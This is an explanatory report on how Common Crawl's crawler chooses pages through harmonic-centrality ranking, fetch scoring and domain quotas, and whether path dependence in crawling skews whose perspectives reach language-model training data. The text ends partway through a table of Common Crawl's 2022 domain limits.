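# Path dependence in web crawling and whose perspectives reach language-model training data

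## How web pages reach a training corpus, and the claim to be tested

A web crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them to find more. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use crawled pages as a main source of training text. A crawler has more addresses on its list than it can fetch, and the pages it fetched in earlier rounds affect which ones it fetches next. A site that was crawled early might therefore stay in the training data while an equally good site never gets in. If the two sites differ in language, region or political outlook, models trained on that data might reflect the imbalance.

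Most of the public evidence concerns Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. Its engineers have explained in slides, papers and mailing-list answers how their crawler picks pages. The large AI companies have published much less about their own crawlers.

### From a link to a training corpus

For example, a page on a local-history blog at blog.example.org might describe a flood. Its domain is the registered name, example.org, and its host is the specific server name under that domain, blog.example.org. One domain can have many hosts, and crawl operators set limits for both domains and hosts.

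Another page links to the flood account, but that helps only if the crawler has fetched that page and the address then enters the frontier, the stored list of known URLs from which the crawler picks what to fetch next. Common Crawl's frontier is a database called CrawlDb. In a set of slides titled *Common Crawl*, the organisation's crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel (2023) gives its size as 25 billion URLs and describes three streams that feed it before each monthly crawl. About 4 billion URLs are links sampled from the preceding crawl. Another 4 billion or so come from sitemaps, files in which site owners list their own pages. A further 1.5 billion come from a one-day exploratory crawl that starts at the homepages of 40 million hosts and domains. Those homepages are seeds, URLs given to the crawler as starting points rather than found through links.

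The flood account can easily drop out at this stage. By Nagel's count, an average monthly crawl of 3 billion pages contained more than 500 billion links to more than 25 billion distinct URLs. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Thrush (2022) asked on the Common Crawl mailing list how URLs enter and leave the crawler's database, CrawlDb. Nagel replied that new URLs are added through a mix of ranking signals and a random factor, up to a limit for each host or domain. Once CrawlDb is full, the choice of what to fetch from it is deterministic, so chance mostly affects which URLs enter it. URLs that the crawler has not observed for 13 months are removed.

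Not every page on the fetch list is fetched. Nagel gives figures of 4 billion URLs listed and 3 billion fetched. Some pages had disappeared, some fetches failed because of network trouble or machine failures, and some site owners had refused access through robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should not fetch. If the fetch succeeds, the page's HTML and a plain-text extract go into a snapshot, which is one published crawl. Common Crawl releases roughly one a month. The links on the flood account become candidates for the next round, so the page begins to influence what else the crawler finds.

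A site owner writing in Search Engine Journal in 2026 found one of the site's articles in only 1 of the last 12 snapshots. The crawler had found the article through a newsletter link and stored it under an address that included the newsletter's tracking codes. A page missing from one snapshot may still be in the archive, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, as Common Crawl (2026) explained in a post on measuring its coverage of a website.

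Developers clean a snapshot before training models on it. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), lists the usual steps: keep only the wanted languages, drop pages that contain words on a blocklist, remove duplicates, and run a quality classifier, a model that scores pages by their predicted usefulness for training. The result is a derived corpus. Google made one of the best known, C4, from a single snapshot in 2019. Later ones include The Pile, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and their makers compete mainly on filtering. But Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, who all work at Common Crawl, point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) that a filter can only keep pages that someone has fetched.

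In the last step, mixing, developers combine the filtered web text with books, code, scientific papers and other sources, and decide how often each one appears in training. In most of the experiments in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), the blend was 73% English Common Crawl text and 27% other sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) shows that a smaller source can supply more of the training text than a larger one. In the final phase of training its model, 12 gigabytes of open-access books, used twice, supplied 16% of the text, while the 58 gigabytes from Common Crawl, of which the developers used less than a third, supplied 12%.

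### Common Crawl's purpose, size and use in training

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of crawl that only search engines could afford. He worried that Google's data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". AI training was not the aim. Baack compiled this history for the Mozilla Foundation from two interviews of about 40 minutes each in mid-2023, with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, plus mailing-list threads, slides and older press interviews. Because he did not interview model developers, the study is stronger on how staff run and understand the crawl than on what happens to the data afterwards.

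Elbaz's purpose also explains why Common Crawl removes so little. The director told Baack that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech needs it left in, and that sorting is up to whoever uses the data. Spam is the main exception. Baack concludes that because Common Crawl hardly edits what it collects, it influences language models mostly through how it decides what to crawl.

The archive has grown past 10 pebibytes, according to Common Crawl's *About* page. Its October 2026 snapshot, announced on Common Crawl's *Blog*, holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August snapshot, which is nearly the same size, drew on 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million domains. Only 0.7 billion of its URLs were new to the archive, so earlier crawls had already visited roughly two thirds of its pages.

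The crawl engineer told Baack that Common Crawl holds a "very, very small" share of the web, and that the idea that it is a copy of the internet, as people often describe it, is "absolutely not true". Nobody can estimate that share well, because nobody knows how big the web is, and software can generate pages without end. When Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked the mailing list for an estimate, Henry Thompson, who has published on using Common Crawl for long-term studies, answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Staff think the sample is "reasonably representative", though they told Baack they were unsure in what sense.

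The crawl is small partly by design. The director said a crawl ten times as large would reach further down the ranking and bring in more junk. This assumes that a site's rank, which is based on links, indicates its quality.

Estimates of how much AI developers rely on Common Crawl's archive vary. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation finding that at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of its data. In a submission to a UK government consultation on copyright, Common Crawl (2024) estimated that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) for nearly all the world's large language models. It did not explain how it reached that figure, and several leading developers keep their training data secret, so the Mozilla finding is the safer guide, although it covers models only up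 to 2023.

For GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in 2020, there are actual numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that the company took 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019 and filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. It then added four smaller sources and sampled them at different rates:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Weight in training | Average passes through the source |
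|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages gathered by scraping links) | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Baack and Common Crawl both repeat the statement that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. That figure describes the dataset OpenAI assembled, while Common Crawl's share of the text the model trained on was 60%. The shares differ because OpenAI sampled more often from sources it considered higher in quality, rather than in proportion to their size. Over 300 billion tokens of training, the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but through less than half of the Common Crawl portion, so a Wikipedia passage counted for nearly eight times as much as a Common Crawl passage of the same length. Any account of whose perspectives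 reach a model has to distinguish the two percentages, because a site can make up much of a corpus but have little weight in training.

### Companies that run their own crawlers

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI collect web text with their own crawlers, according to Baack. Anthropic also says it uses robots to gather public web data for model development.

These companies publish crawler information mostly for site owners who want to allow or block the crawlers. OpenAI's page on GPTBot, its crawler for training text, lists the name GPTBot uses to identify itself, its network addresses and instructions for blocking it. The page does not cover how GPTBot finds URLs, which it fetches first, how many it takes from one site or when it returns. According to the page, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search when a site allows both GPTBot and the company's search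 crawler. In that case, the search product's priorities could also shape the training text, but OpenAI does not describe those priorities either.

Meta lists a crawler named Meta-ExternalAgent, whose uses include training foundation models. Fortune (2024) reported that the company disclosed it only by adding a tab to a website for developers in late July 2024. A spokesperson said Meta had run a crawler under another name "for years", for purposes such as link previews. Findings about Common Crawl apply to these companies only to the extent that their schedulers resemble Common Crawl's, which outsiders can do little to check.

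### Path dependence and plain bias

Two hypothetical sites, A and B, are equally good by any standard a developer might apply. They have the same number of pages and the same number of inbound links. The first crawl reaches only a small part of the web and, by chance, fetches one page that links to A and none that link to B.

Only A's address goes into the frontier. In the second crawl, the crawler fetches A and then A's neighbours, some of which link back to A. The operator then scores sites by how well connected they are. Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality, which is high when many sites can reach a site through few links. The scores are calculated from the web graph, a map of which sites link to which. This map includes only links found on pages already crawled, so A has a score and B has none. The third crawl takes more pages from A.

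A second run of the whole process on the same web could start from a page that links to B. If B ends up with the lead that A had before, the outcome is path-dependent, meaning that a different start would have led to a different corpus. If A and B end up level from either start, the effect of the early luck has disappeared.

Plain bias, unlike path dependence, would favour the same sites wherever the crawl started. Nagel gives several reasons why English may be overrepresented in Common Crawl, none of which depends on the crawler's starting seeds. The crawler requests English first and runs from a data centre in Virginia, so multilingual sites tend to send it their English pages. Nearby servers also respond faster. In Nagel's measurements, pages under .us took an average of 895 milliseconds, and those under .vn, Vietnam's code, took 1,954.

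Path dependence and bias are hard to tell apart from outside, because a biased crawler also returns to the same sites month after month. So does a crawler that follows popularity, if some sites really do attract more links than others. Knowing which URLs the crawler had found and passed over would help, but CrawlDb, which holds that information, is not public, as Nagel told Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*. The distinction still matters in practice, because new seeds could undo path dependence but would do little about a crawler that requests the English version of every site.

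### The claim in five premises

For the history of a crawl to affect whose perspectives a model learns, five things have to be true:

1. What the crawler fetches next depends on what it fetched before.
2. This dependence preserves or enlarges early differences between sites.
3. Favoured and disfavoured sites differ in perspective, which here means what one can measure of a source's standpoint: its language, dialect, region, social position or political leaning.
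4. The difference survives filtering and mixing.
5. Models absorb it.

Common Crawl's engineers supply good evidence for the first. Paris and colleagues write that each monthly fetch list derives from the previous CrawlDb, and Nagel writes in his slides that the link graph of three monthly crawls steers the next three. The chain can be traced back to 2013, when the search engine Blekko began donating its rankings and metadata for 140 million websites. In *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (2016), a mailing-list user asked why the crawler had missed a page only one ordinary link deep. Nagel explained that the crawler did not follow links directly at the time and that most of its URLs came from Blekko and another company, Moz. The following May, Common Crawl (2017) published its first in-house web graph, built from that year's February, March and April crawls, partly to get a ranked list of hosts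 for expanding the frontier. The first graph to steer the crawler therefore probably reflected some of a search company's choices.

Common Crawl expects starting points to matter. In Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026), Laurie Burchell describes how the organisation turned a donation from the Qatar Computing Research Institute into 18,200 usable seeds. These should increase the amount of Arabic in the archive as the crawler explores the sites around them, though this is a forecast, not yet a result. The institute had also drawn its list from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives, so the seeds do more to promote known sites than to add unknown ones.

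The second premise is harder to establish, and it does not follow from the first. Suppose each monthly crawl passes on 90% of A's lead over B. Every crawl then depends on the one before, yet after a year little more than a quarter of the lead remains. Some of Common Crawl's rules also tend to shrink the lead. The scoring gives extra credit to URLs that the crawler has never fetched, and sitemaps bring in pages that no crawled page links to. The outcome depends on whether these effects are larger than the opposing effect of the link graph, and on whether the lead ever reaches lock-in, a state that lasts unless someone intervenes.

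Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) argues that because Common Crawl prioritises frequently linked domains, it is less likely to include those of digitally marginalised communities. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from how the crawler works. Measuring the effect would require comparing the sites that were included with those that were not.

The fourth premise could fail in either direction. A filter may remove what the crawler over-collected or introduce a new skew, and mixing then changes the proportions again. If the third, fourth and fifth premises held without the first two, models would still learn from a lopsided sample of the web, but the history of the crawl would not be the cause. The fifth premise also depends on what happens after a model is trained on the corpus. Baack notes that developers rely on later fine-tuning, including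 reinforcement learning from human feedback, to contain toxic material that the filters let through. Such fine-tuning might also soften or hide a skew in perspective that the model picked up from its corpus.

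## Crawl priority: which URL is fetched next

Cho, Garcia-Molina and Page (1998) point out in *Efficient crawling through URL ordering* that order matters only when a crawler has to stop before fetching every page. Common Crawl stops very early. According to Nagel, a single sitemap index can list up to 2.5 billion URLs, almost enough to fill a monthly crawl. Extra machines would only partly help, because the crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which limits a two-week crawl to about 240,000 pages from any one host.

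### Rules for ordering the frontier

The simplest rule is breadth-first: fetch URLs in the order in which the crawler found them. Another is backlink count, under which the crawler next fetches the URL that the most already-fetched pages link to. PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine, also counts links, but a link is worth more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score and few other links. In the form used by Najork and Wiener (2001), in *Breadth-first search crawling yields high-quality pages*, the score of a page p is

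PageRank(p) = d/T + (1 − d) × Σ PageRank(q)/C(q)

The sum runs over the pages q that link to p. C(q) is the number of links on q, T is the total number of pages, and d is usually between 0.1 and 0.15. An imaginary surfer follows random links but, with probability d, jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

Cho and his co-authors compared these rules on a stored copy of Stanford University's website. Their simulated crawlers started at the Stanford homepage, from which only 179,000 of the 225,000 pages could be reached under any rule. The task was to find, as early as possible, the 1,400 pages with at least 100 inbound links. PageRank order did better than backlink count, even though the target pages were defined by their backlinks. When the researchers traced the backlink crawler by hand, they found that it would enter a cluster of pages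 that linked to one another. Those links raised the pages' counts, so the crawler stayed in the cluster before fetching more popular pages elsewhere. They concluded that early link counts are biased by the starting point and that "this bias gets worse as the crawl proceeds".

So at least one link-based rule enlarges early differences. Cho and colleagues thought PageRank order worked better regardless of the starting point, but their main crawls all began at the same homepage, so they based this on how the rule works and did not test it.

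Recalculating PageRank during a crawl takes a lot of computation. OPIC (On-line Page Importance Computation) is a substitute that needs less. Every page starts with the same amount of "cash". When the crawler fetches a page, it divides that page's cash equally among the pages it links to, so a page with 1 unit of cash and four links passes 0.25 to each. The crawler then fetches the page with the most cash.

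Baeza-Yates, Castillo and colleagues (2005), in *Crawling a Country*, simulated these rules and several others on near-complete crawls of the Chilean and Greek web, each of 2.4 to 3.6 million pages. They scored each rule by the share of total PageRank its crawler had collected, averaged over the whole crawl. Fetching pages in random order would score about 0.5.

| Rule | What the crawler fetches next | Score |
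|---|---|---|
| Backlink count | The URL with the most links from fetched pages | 0.50 |
| Breadth-first | The URL it found earliest | 0.64 |
| Batch PageRank | The highest PageRank, recalculated every 100,000 pages | 0.63 |
| OPIC | The URL with the most cash | 0.67 |
| Larger sites first | A page from the site with the most pages waiting | 0.67 |
| Previous crawl's PageRank, new pages last | Known pages by old score, then everything else | 0.68 |
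| Previous crawl's PageRank, random scores for new pages | Old and new pages mixed | 0.70 |

The last two rules are the closest to Common Crawl's current practice because they use one crawl to guide another. Baeza-Yates and his co-authors tested them only once, using May scores for the Greek web to guide a simulated crawl of the same web in September. The May scores covered 55% of the September pages, and those pages held 72% of the PageRank. Using the earlier scores therefore worked, though it gained at most three points over OPIC.

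Under the "new pages last" rule, a page that the May crawl had missed has to wait until the crawler has finished with the pages it already knew, a delay the table doesn't show. A crawler with room for half of the Greek web could have filled nearly all of it with known pages. This would hardly lower its score, because PageRank favours older pages, as Baeza-Yates and colleagues acknowledge. Even by this measure, mixing new pages in at random scored slightly better, so favouring known pages brought no benefit in this test.

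### Harmonic centrality

Harmonic centrality, the measure Common Crawl uses, depends on distance. For a site x, it is the sum over all other sites y of one divided by the distance from y to x:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The distance d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. If 10 sites are one link away from x and 100 are two links away, x scores 10 + 50 = 60. Another site with 20 at each distance scores 20 + 10 = 30. x has half as many direct links but twice the score, because the sites linking to it are better connected.

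In *Axioms for Centrality*, Boldi and Vigna (2013) describe harmonic centrality as a correction to closeness centrality, an older measure that works poorly when sites cannot reach each other through links. Of the measures they examined, only harmonic centrality had all the simple properties they thought a centrality measure should have. Common Crawl chose it for the more practical reason that Nagel considers it more robust than PageRank against link spam, meaning links that people create only to raise a site's rank.

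The choice between harmonic centrality and PageRank affects which domains get priority. In 2022 rankings that Nagel reproduces, Brigham Young University's domain is 394th by harmonic centrality, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's at 438th. By PageRank, Carnegie Mellon's is 593rd and Brigham Young's is 2,736th.

Harmonic centrality also gives a new site a high score if it has one link from a well-connected site. Suppose a hub has 1,000 sites one link away and 10,000 sites two links away, for a score of 6,000. A new site whose only inbound link comes from that hub is one link further from each of those sites. It gets 1 for the hub, 500 for the nearer sites and 3,333 for the others. The total is 3,834, nearly two thirds of the hub's score. If the crawler does not fetch a page that carries the link, the new site's score is zero.

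### Common Crawl's three periods

From 2008 to 2012 Common Crawl used a crawler that its engineer Ahad Rana wrote. It produced three datasets with 8.5 billion page captures. Nagel's slides list PageRank as the crawler's method of prioritising links, but Network Repository's *web-cc12-hostgraph* page, which describes a graph made from the August 2012 data, says that the crawler gathered pages breadth-first. Both could be true if the crawler followed links breadth-first and used PageRank to choose what went on the list of URLs to fetch, but neither source describes the procedure in enough detail to tell.

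In 2013 Common Crawl switched to Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, and to URL lists donated by Blekko. Nutch did not follow links in this period, so the pages it fetched one month did not affect, through links, what it could fetch the next. Nagel (2016) notes in the conference slides *Crawling the Web for* that without a steady supply of donated URLs, both the freshness and the coverage of the data decline. Blekko's donations ended in early 2015. Between 2013 and 2016 the crawler fetched 55 billion pages from only 7.5 billion distinct URLs, so it captured the average URL about seven times. An externally supplied URL list is evidently enough to keep a crawl returning to the same pages, even with no feedback from its own link graph.

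According to those slides, following links was "not ready yet" in 2016 because Common Crawl first needed a way to pick out relevant pages with little duplication and spam. In 2017 it published a web graph with 385 million hosts as nodes and 2.5 billion edges for the links between them. It used this graph to produce the ranking, and has set crawl priorities by harmonic centrality since then. In October 2017, following links led the crawler into a spam cluster, where it fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl. Those pages linked to 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it crawls per domain and by trying to detect and block the worst clusters.

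### How the crawler scores a URL

Harmonic centrality ranks domains, but the crawler has to choose individual pages. It uses OPIC or counts of inbound links to turn a domain's score into scores for its pages. In his reply to Thrush, Nagel described how the crawler then builds a fetch list from CrawlDb:

1. It takes the page's score.
2. It adds a small amount for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched the page.
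3. It subtracts a small amount for every day since it last came across the URL.
4. It subtracts a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged on the last visit, with similar deductions for some other results.
5. It skips any URL whose total is below a threshold.
6. It sorts the remaining URLs of each domain and host by score and takes them from the top until it reaches that domain's or host's limit.

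Nagel gave no values for these amounts, though the balance between them determines how much history matters. Step 1 favours established pages, and Nagel said it is why a few high-scoring URLs appear in every or nearly every crawl. Step 2 works against this, because a page's bonus grows each day the crawler passes it over. Steps 2 and 4 also affect how long the crawler waits before returning to a page.

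Step 3 depends less obviously on crawl history, but it may be the step that harms a small site most. The crawler comes across a URL when it fetches a page that links to that URL or when a sitemap lists it. If the pages that link to a small site fall out of the crawl, the site's URLs begin to lose points even though the site hasn't changed. URLs that the crawler hasn't come across for 13 months are removed from the database.

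Domain ranks also come in at step 6, because better-connected domains have higher limits.

An older version of Nutch had a more direct form of feedback. In the draft proposal *Fixing the OPIC algorithm in Nutch*, Krugler (2006) warned that Nutch's partial implementation of OPIC inflated a page's score when the crawler fetched it again, so refetching alone made the page look more important. There is no sign that this fault survives in Common Crawl's system, which takes its domain scores from a separately computed graph.

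### How one crawl steers the next

In 2023, Nagel described a cycle in which the graph from three monthly crawls guides the next three. On that schedule, a link found in January affects a domain's rank from April. The cycle may since have shortened. Common Crawl released graphs for May to July 2025 and June to August 2025, so the three-month windows now overlap. If the crawler still uses the latest available graph, as Nagel told Stegrell in 2023, a new link can begin to affect a domain's rank after a month.

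A link counts only if the crawler has fetched a page containing it within the three-month window. The crawler obeys robots.txt, so it never finds links on pages that site owners block it from fetching. It also leaves out large parts of the web, including social media, so if a community group's address circulates mainly in social media posts, the links in those posts don't count.

This example, with invented numbers, shows when such a loop enlarges a lead. Two groups of sites, A and B, are equally good and large. The crawler fetches 100 pages per round, and each page contains one link, to a page in the same group. By chance, the first round takes 60 pages from A and 40 from B. After that, the crawler divides its fetches in proportion to the square of the number of links it found to each group in the previous round, so a group with 1.5 times as many links gets 2.25 times as many fetches. The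 squaring represents any rule that gives the leading group more fetches than its share of links would.

The second version gives never-fetched URLs a bonus that reserves 40 of the 100 fetches for them, 20 from each group. The third uses a larger bonus that reserves 60. The table gives the number of pages from A.

| Round | No bonus | Bonus reserves 40 | Bonus reserves 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
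| 2 | 69 | 62 | 58 |
| 3 | 84 | 63 | 56 |
| 4 | 96 | 65 | 55 |
| 5 | 100 | 66 | 54 |
| 6 | 100 | 68 | 53 |

Without the bonus, group B has almost disappeared by the fifth round. The smaller bonus keeps B in the crawl, but A's share still rises and settles at about 72. Only the larger bonus gradually eliminates A's lead. In this setup, the turning point is 50 reserved fetches, half of the total. The result is path dependent because the columns would show B's share instead of A's if chance had favoured B in the first round.

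These results depend heavily on the squaring. If the crawler divided its fetches in proportion to links, A would stay at 60 for ever without a bonus, and any bonus would shrink the lead. Links between the groups would shrink it too. Common Crawl's practice of taking URLs from the top of a sorted list favours leaders more than proportionally, while its limits per domain stop a leader from getting every fetch. Without the actual weights, nobody outside Common Crawl can calculate which column its crawler resembles.

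### Forces that weaken the loop

Three of Common Crawl's measures bring in pages regardless of how the last crawl went. It uses a random factor when adding URLs to its database, runs an exploratory crawl that starts from homepages and follows links for nine rounds in a day, and samples about 20 million sitemaps.

These measures partly depend on the loop themselves. According to Nagel's slides, the crawler also uses the harmonic centrality ranks to choose which sitemaps and homepages to sample. It always includes those of top-ranking domains and only sometimes those of lower-ranking ones. Sites that no fetched page has ever linked to have a poor chance of having their sitemaps read, though they need it most.

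The crawls still include many new pages. About a third of the URLs in the August 2026 snapshot were new to the crawler, similar to the 32% in July 2025 and 28% in November 2025, based on figures in Vaughan's *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (2025) and *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (2025). The crawler therefore does not merely revisit the same URLs, but a new URL need not belong to a new site. A newspaper that the crawler has visited for a decade publishes hundreds of new URLs a week, and the announcements do not separate these from the first page of a newly found blog.

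A domain can also receive a rank before the crawler has visited it. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) describes a graph of 118.0 million domains, 63.2% of which are "dangling", meaning that the graph contains no links out of them. According to Common Crawl, a host can be dangling because the crawler found a link to it but never fetched it, fetched it but found no links to other hosts, or got only an error page. All three groups still receive ranks. The never-fetched group must be large, because in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (2026), Vaughan reports captures from 37.1 million domains and a graph of 134.2 million, a gap far too wide to come only from the graph's use of three crawls instead of one.

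About 30 million domains in the July 2026 graph form a core in which each can reach every other by following links. A domain's first link from this core makes most of the difference to its score, because all 30 million domains then count towards it and further links from the core can only shorten the distances. So a site that the crawler skipped loses little, provided a fetched page in the core links to it. However, Common Crawl uses ranks, and where many domains have similar scores, a small difference in distance can lower a site's rank by many places.

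The crawler can't use a site's links to find or score other sites until it has fetched that site. Suppose fifty local-history blogs link to one another and a page in the core links to just one of them. Until the crawler fetches that blog, the other forty-nine have no score. If no page in the core links to any of the fifty, the crawler can find them only through a sitemap, a homepage seed or a donated list. The loop is therefore likely to be weak for single sites and stronger for communities of sites that link mostly among themselves.

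### How a crawl distorts the graph built from it

The graph that Common Crawl ranks is a record of its own crawls, and it changes in ways that the web does not. The graph for June to August 2025 had 207.6 million domains, 76% more than the one for May to July 2026. The web cannot have lost over 40% of its domains in eleven months. Almost all of the difference is in dangling domains, which the crawler has found only through links. These fell from 161.4 million to 74.5 million, while domains with outgoing links fell only from about 46 million to about 43 million. The set of domains the crawler has visited is therefore fairly stable, but the set it has only seen linked varies widely, probably because of changes in spam, filtering and which pages it fetched. Small and new sites are likely to be in the unstable set.

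Researchers have found related distortions in smaller crawls. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sampling Web Pages* (2009) tested methods meant to sample the web fairly by following links at random, and some of the samples over-represented pages with high PageRank and pages with many outgoing links. *Decoding the structure of the WWW* compared four datasets from different crawls to find out which supposed properties of the web come from the crawler. It distinguished the crawls' results using pairs of pages that link to each other.

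An incomplete graph yields inaccurate ranks. Pezzuti, MacAvaney and Tonellotto (2025), in *Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling*, left PageRank out of their comparison because they considered its scores unreliable on a crawl of 29 million pages. Their own crawler instead ranks pages by a language model's estimate of quality. Missing pages can lengthen or break the paths to a site but never shorten them, so a partial crawl never makes a site's harmonic centrality score too high. The score is too low for sites whose neighbours the crawler has missed, which moves other sites up the ranking. PageRank can err in both directions, because a page may score too high if the crawler has fetched mainly the pages that link back to it.

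Najork and Wiener crawled 328 million pages breadth-first over 58 days and found that the crawler reached important pages early. On the first day, it fetched 91 of the 100 pages with the highest PageRank. To check whether pages ranked high only because the crawler had reached them early, they also calculated PageRank from the first 28 days alone. Of the top million pages in the full crawl, 76% were already in the top million. They suggested that the most important pages have links from so many hosts that a crawler finds them early wherever it starts.

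This is good evidence that the top of the ranking is robust, but it doesn't show whether a different starting point would change the ranking, because both rankings come from the same crawl and the second graph contains the first. A million pages is only 0.3% of the crawl. Path dependence would matter most further down the ranking, among sites with few links.

In *The Structure of Broad Topics on the Web*, Chakrabarti, Joshi and colleagues (2002) varied the starting topic. They sorted web pages into 482 topics with an automatic classifier and started random walks, which follow one random link after another, from pages on very different topics. When the walks could follow links in both directions, the mix of topics they reached gradually became the same wherever they started. When the walks could only follow links forwards, as a crawler does, they stayed on the starting topic for longer and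 did not approach the overall mix. They also stayed on some topics much longer than on others. For breadth-first crawls, the researchers found that a bias in the seeds persists for a few links and then slowly fades.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the second premise, that the loop preserves or enlarges early differences, and its results are mixed. The influence of a crawl's starting point does fade, but slowly and unevenly. The web of 2002 was far smaller, and the study measured topics, not languages or political leanings. Its crawls also had no ranking that carried over from one to the next, and such a ranking could make the influence fade more slowly.

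### Site owners who try to raise their rank

Common Crawl publishes its rankings, and people who optimise websites for search engines have begun to use them. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool by the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt that gives the harmonic centrality ranks of about 18 million domains over five periods from 2023 to 2025. Users compare their domains' ranks with competitors' and check whether new links have improved them. In *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026), Common Crawl announced a similar tool that charts the history of any domain in the top 1,000.

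Burns, who works for Common Crawl and also in search optimisation at the software company Intuit, reasons that the crawler visits sites with high centrality more often, so they appear in more snapshots and make up more of the training data. The last step is the weakest because developers usually remove duplicates, so a page that appears unchanged in ten snapshots may count only once. Burns himself thinks real authority is probably the main reason chatbots often cite the top-ranked domains.

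Burns's practical advice is sounder. He tells site owners that one link from the core of the web could do more for them than dozens from isolated sites, and the formula supports this. In the earlier example, one link from a modest hub added 3,834 points, while fifty links from sites that nobody links to would add 50. But Burns describes harmonic centrality as a measure of how many other domains a site can reach. Common Crawl's post on its statistics site defines it by how easily others can reach the site. The direction matters because anyone can add outgoing links to their own pages.

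Buying an expired domain is another way to obtain inbound links. In *Page Rank in 2025*, Bertasi (2025) asked the Common Crawl mailing list for comments on a project that would use PageRank, calculated from web data, to find expired domains worth buying. Nagel expressed interest and explained why he had not got standard anti-spam rankings to work well. These rankings need clean starting lists of trusted or spammy sites, but large respectable domains may link to spam, and spam sites disappear so quickly that last month's list is out of date.

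Common Crawl instead relies on simple signs of spam, such as a low-ranking domain with a very large number of subdomains. In 2021, the blogging platform blogspot.com had more than 5 million subdomains, more than any of the suspected spam domains in Nagel's example, but its high rank (24th) kept it far down the list. A new blogging platform that few sites link to would not have that protection.

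## Domain quotas: how much of each site is taken

A domain quota is the maximum number of URLs a crawler will keep or fetch from one domain. Common Crawl calls this a budget and sets it by the domain's harmonic centrality rank, so a new blogging platform with few inbound links gets a small budget.

The quota stops very large sites from filling the crawl, which leaves room for many small ones. But because the limit rises with rank, the crawler can take far more from a well-connected site than from an equally large site that few others link to.

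### Why crawlers limit domains

The November 2025 crawl that Vaughan announced took 2.29 billion pages from 36.8 million domains, an average of about 62 pages per domain. At 1,000 pages per domain, the same number of pages would have covered only 2.3 million domains.

Common Crawl's users argued about this trade-off after Meusel (2015), in *Crawling Strategy of newer Crawls*, suggested crawling the pages listed in the sitemaps of high-ranking domains. Tom Morris objected that crawling entire domains on a fixed budget means crawling fewer of them. Martin Hepp, whose paper had prompted the suggestion, replied that large sites which generate their pages from a database would then always be partly covered. Missing pages are a more serious loss from a newspaper's archive than from some other sites. A contributor to another thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked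 whether anyone needs an unpopular YouTube video or an out-of-stock Amazon product page in the crawl.

*IRLbot* (Lee, Leonard and colleagues, 2009) describes a crawler that set each domain's quota by the number of other domains that linked to it. The crawler, which Nagel's slides cite for the idea of a budget, fetched 6.4 billion pages in 41 days in 2007. Without quotas, it kept running into sites that generated pages or hostnames without end. The simplest fix, the same quota for every domain, would have stopped those sites, but Lee and his colleagues rejected it because it would also have cut off large legitimate sites such as blogspot.com, which claimed over 50 million users, each with a separate hostname. They counted links from other domains because spammers can create pages and hostnames for free but have to pay for every domain.

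IRLbot gave the 10,000 top-ranking domains quotas of between 10 and 10,000 pages per time window, and gave all others 10. URLs over the quota waited in a queue, and the domain might have gained more links by the time the crawler reached them. IRLbot took an average of 1.2 pages from domains with one inbound link and 43,000 from domains with at least 512,000 inbound links. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that a low rank mostly means that a site has few inbound links, not that its content is useless.

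*Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* (Cui, Sparkman and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same research group, describes the general form of such quotas. They fall with rank down to a cut-off and then stay at a small default, which can be three to five orders of magnitude below the top quotas. The researchers see no need to tell spam from obscure legitimate sites below the cut-off, because a crawler can visit both at the same slow rate. This makes sense for avoiding traps, but in a training corpus it means that an unknown local newspaper gets the same allowance as a spam site.

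The choice of ranking also affects how much spam gets in. Cui and colleagues checked the top 1,000 domains of two large crawls by hand and found that PageRank and OPIC had each let in more than 30 spam domains. Ranking by the number of domains exactly two links away let in one spam domain in the first crawl and two in the second. The study did not test harmonic centrality, which also gives weight to sites two links away.

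### Common Crawl's limits

Nagel gives the limits for 2022. No later figures seem to be public.

| Limit | Top domains | Tail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
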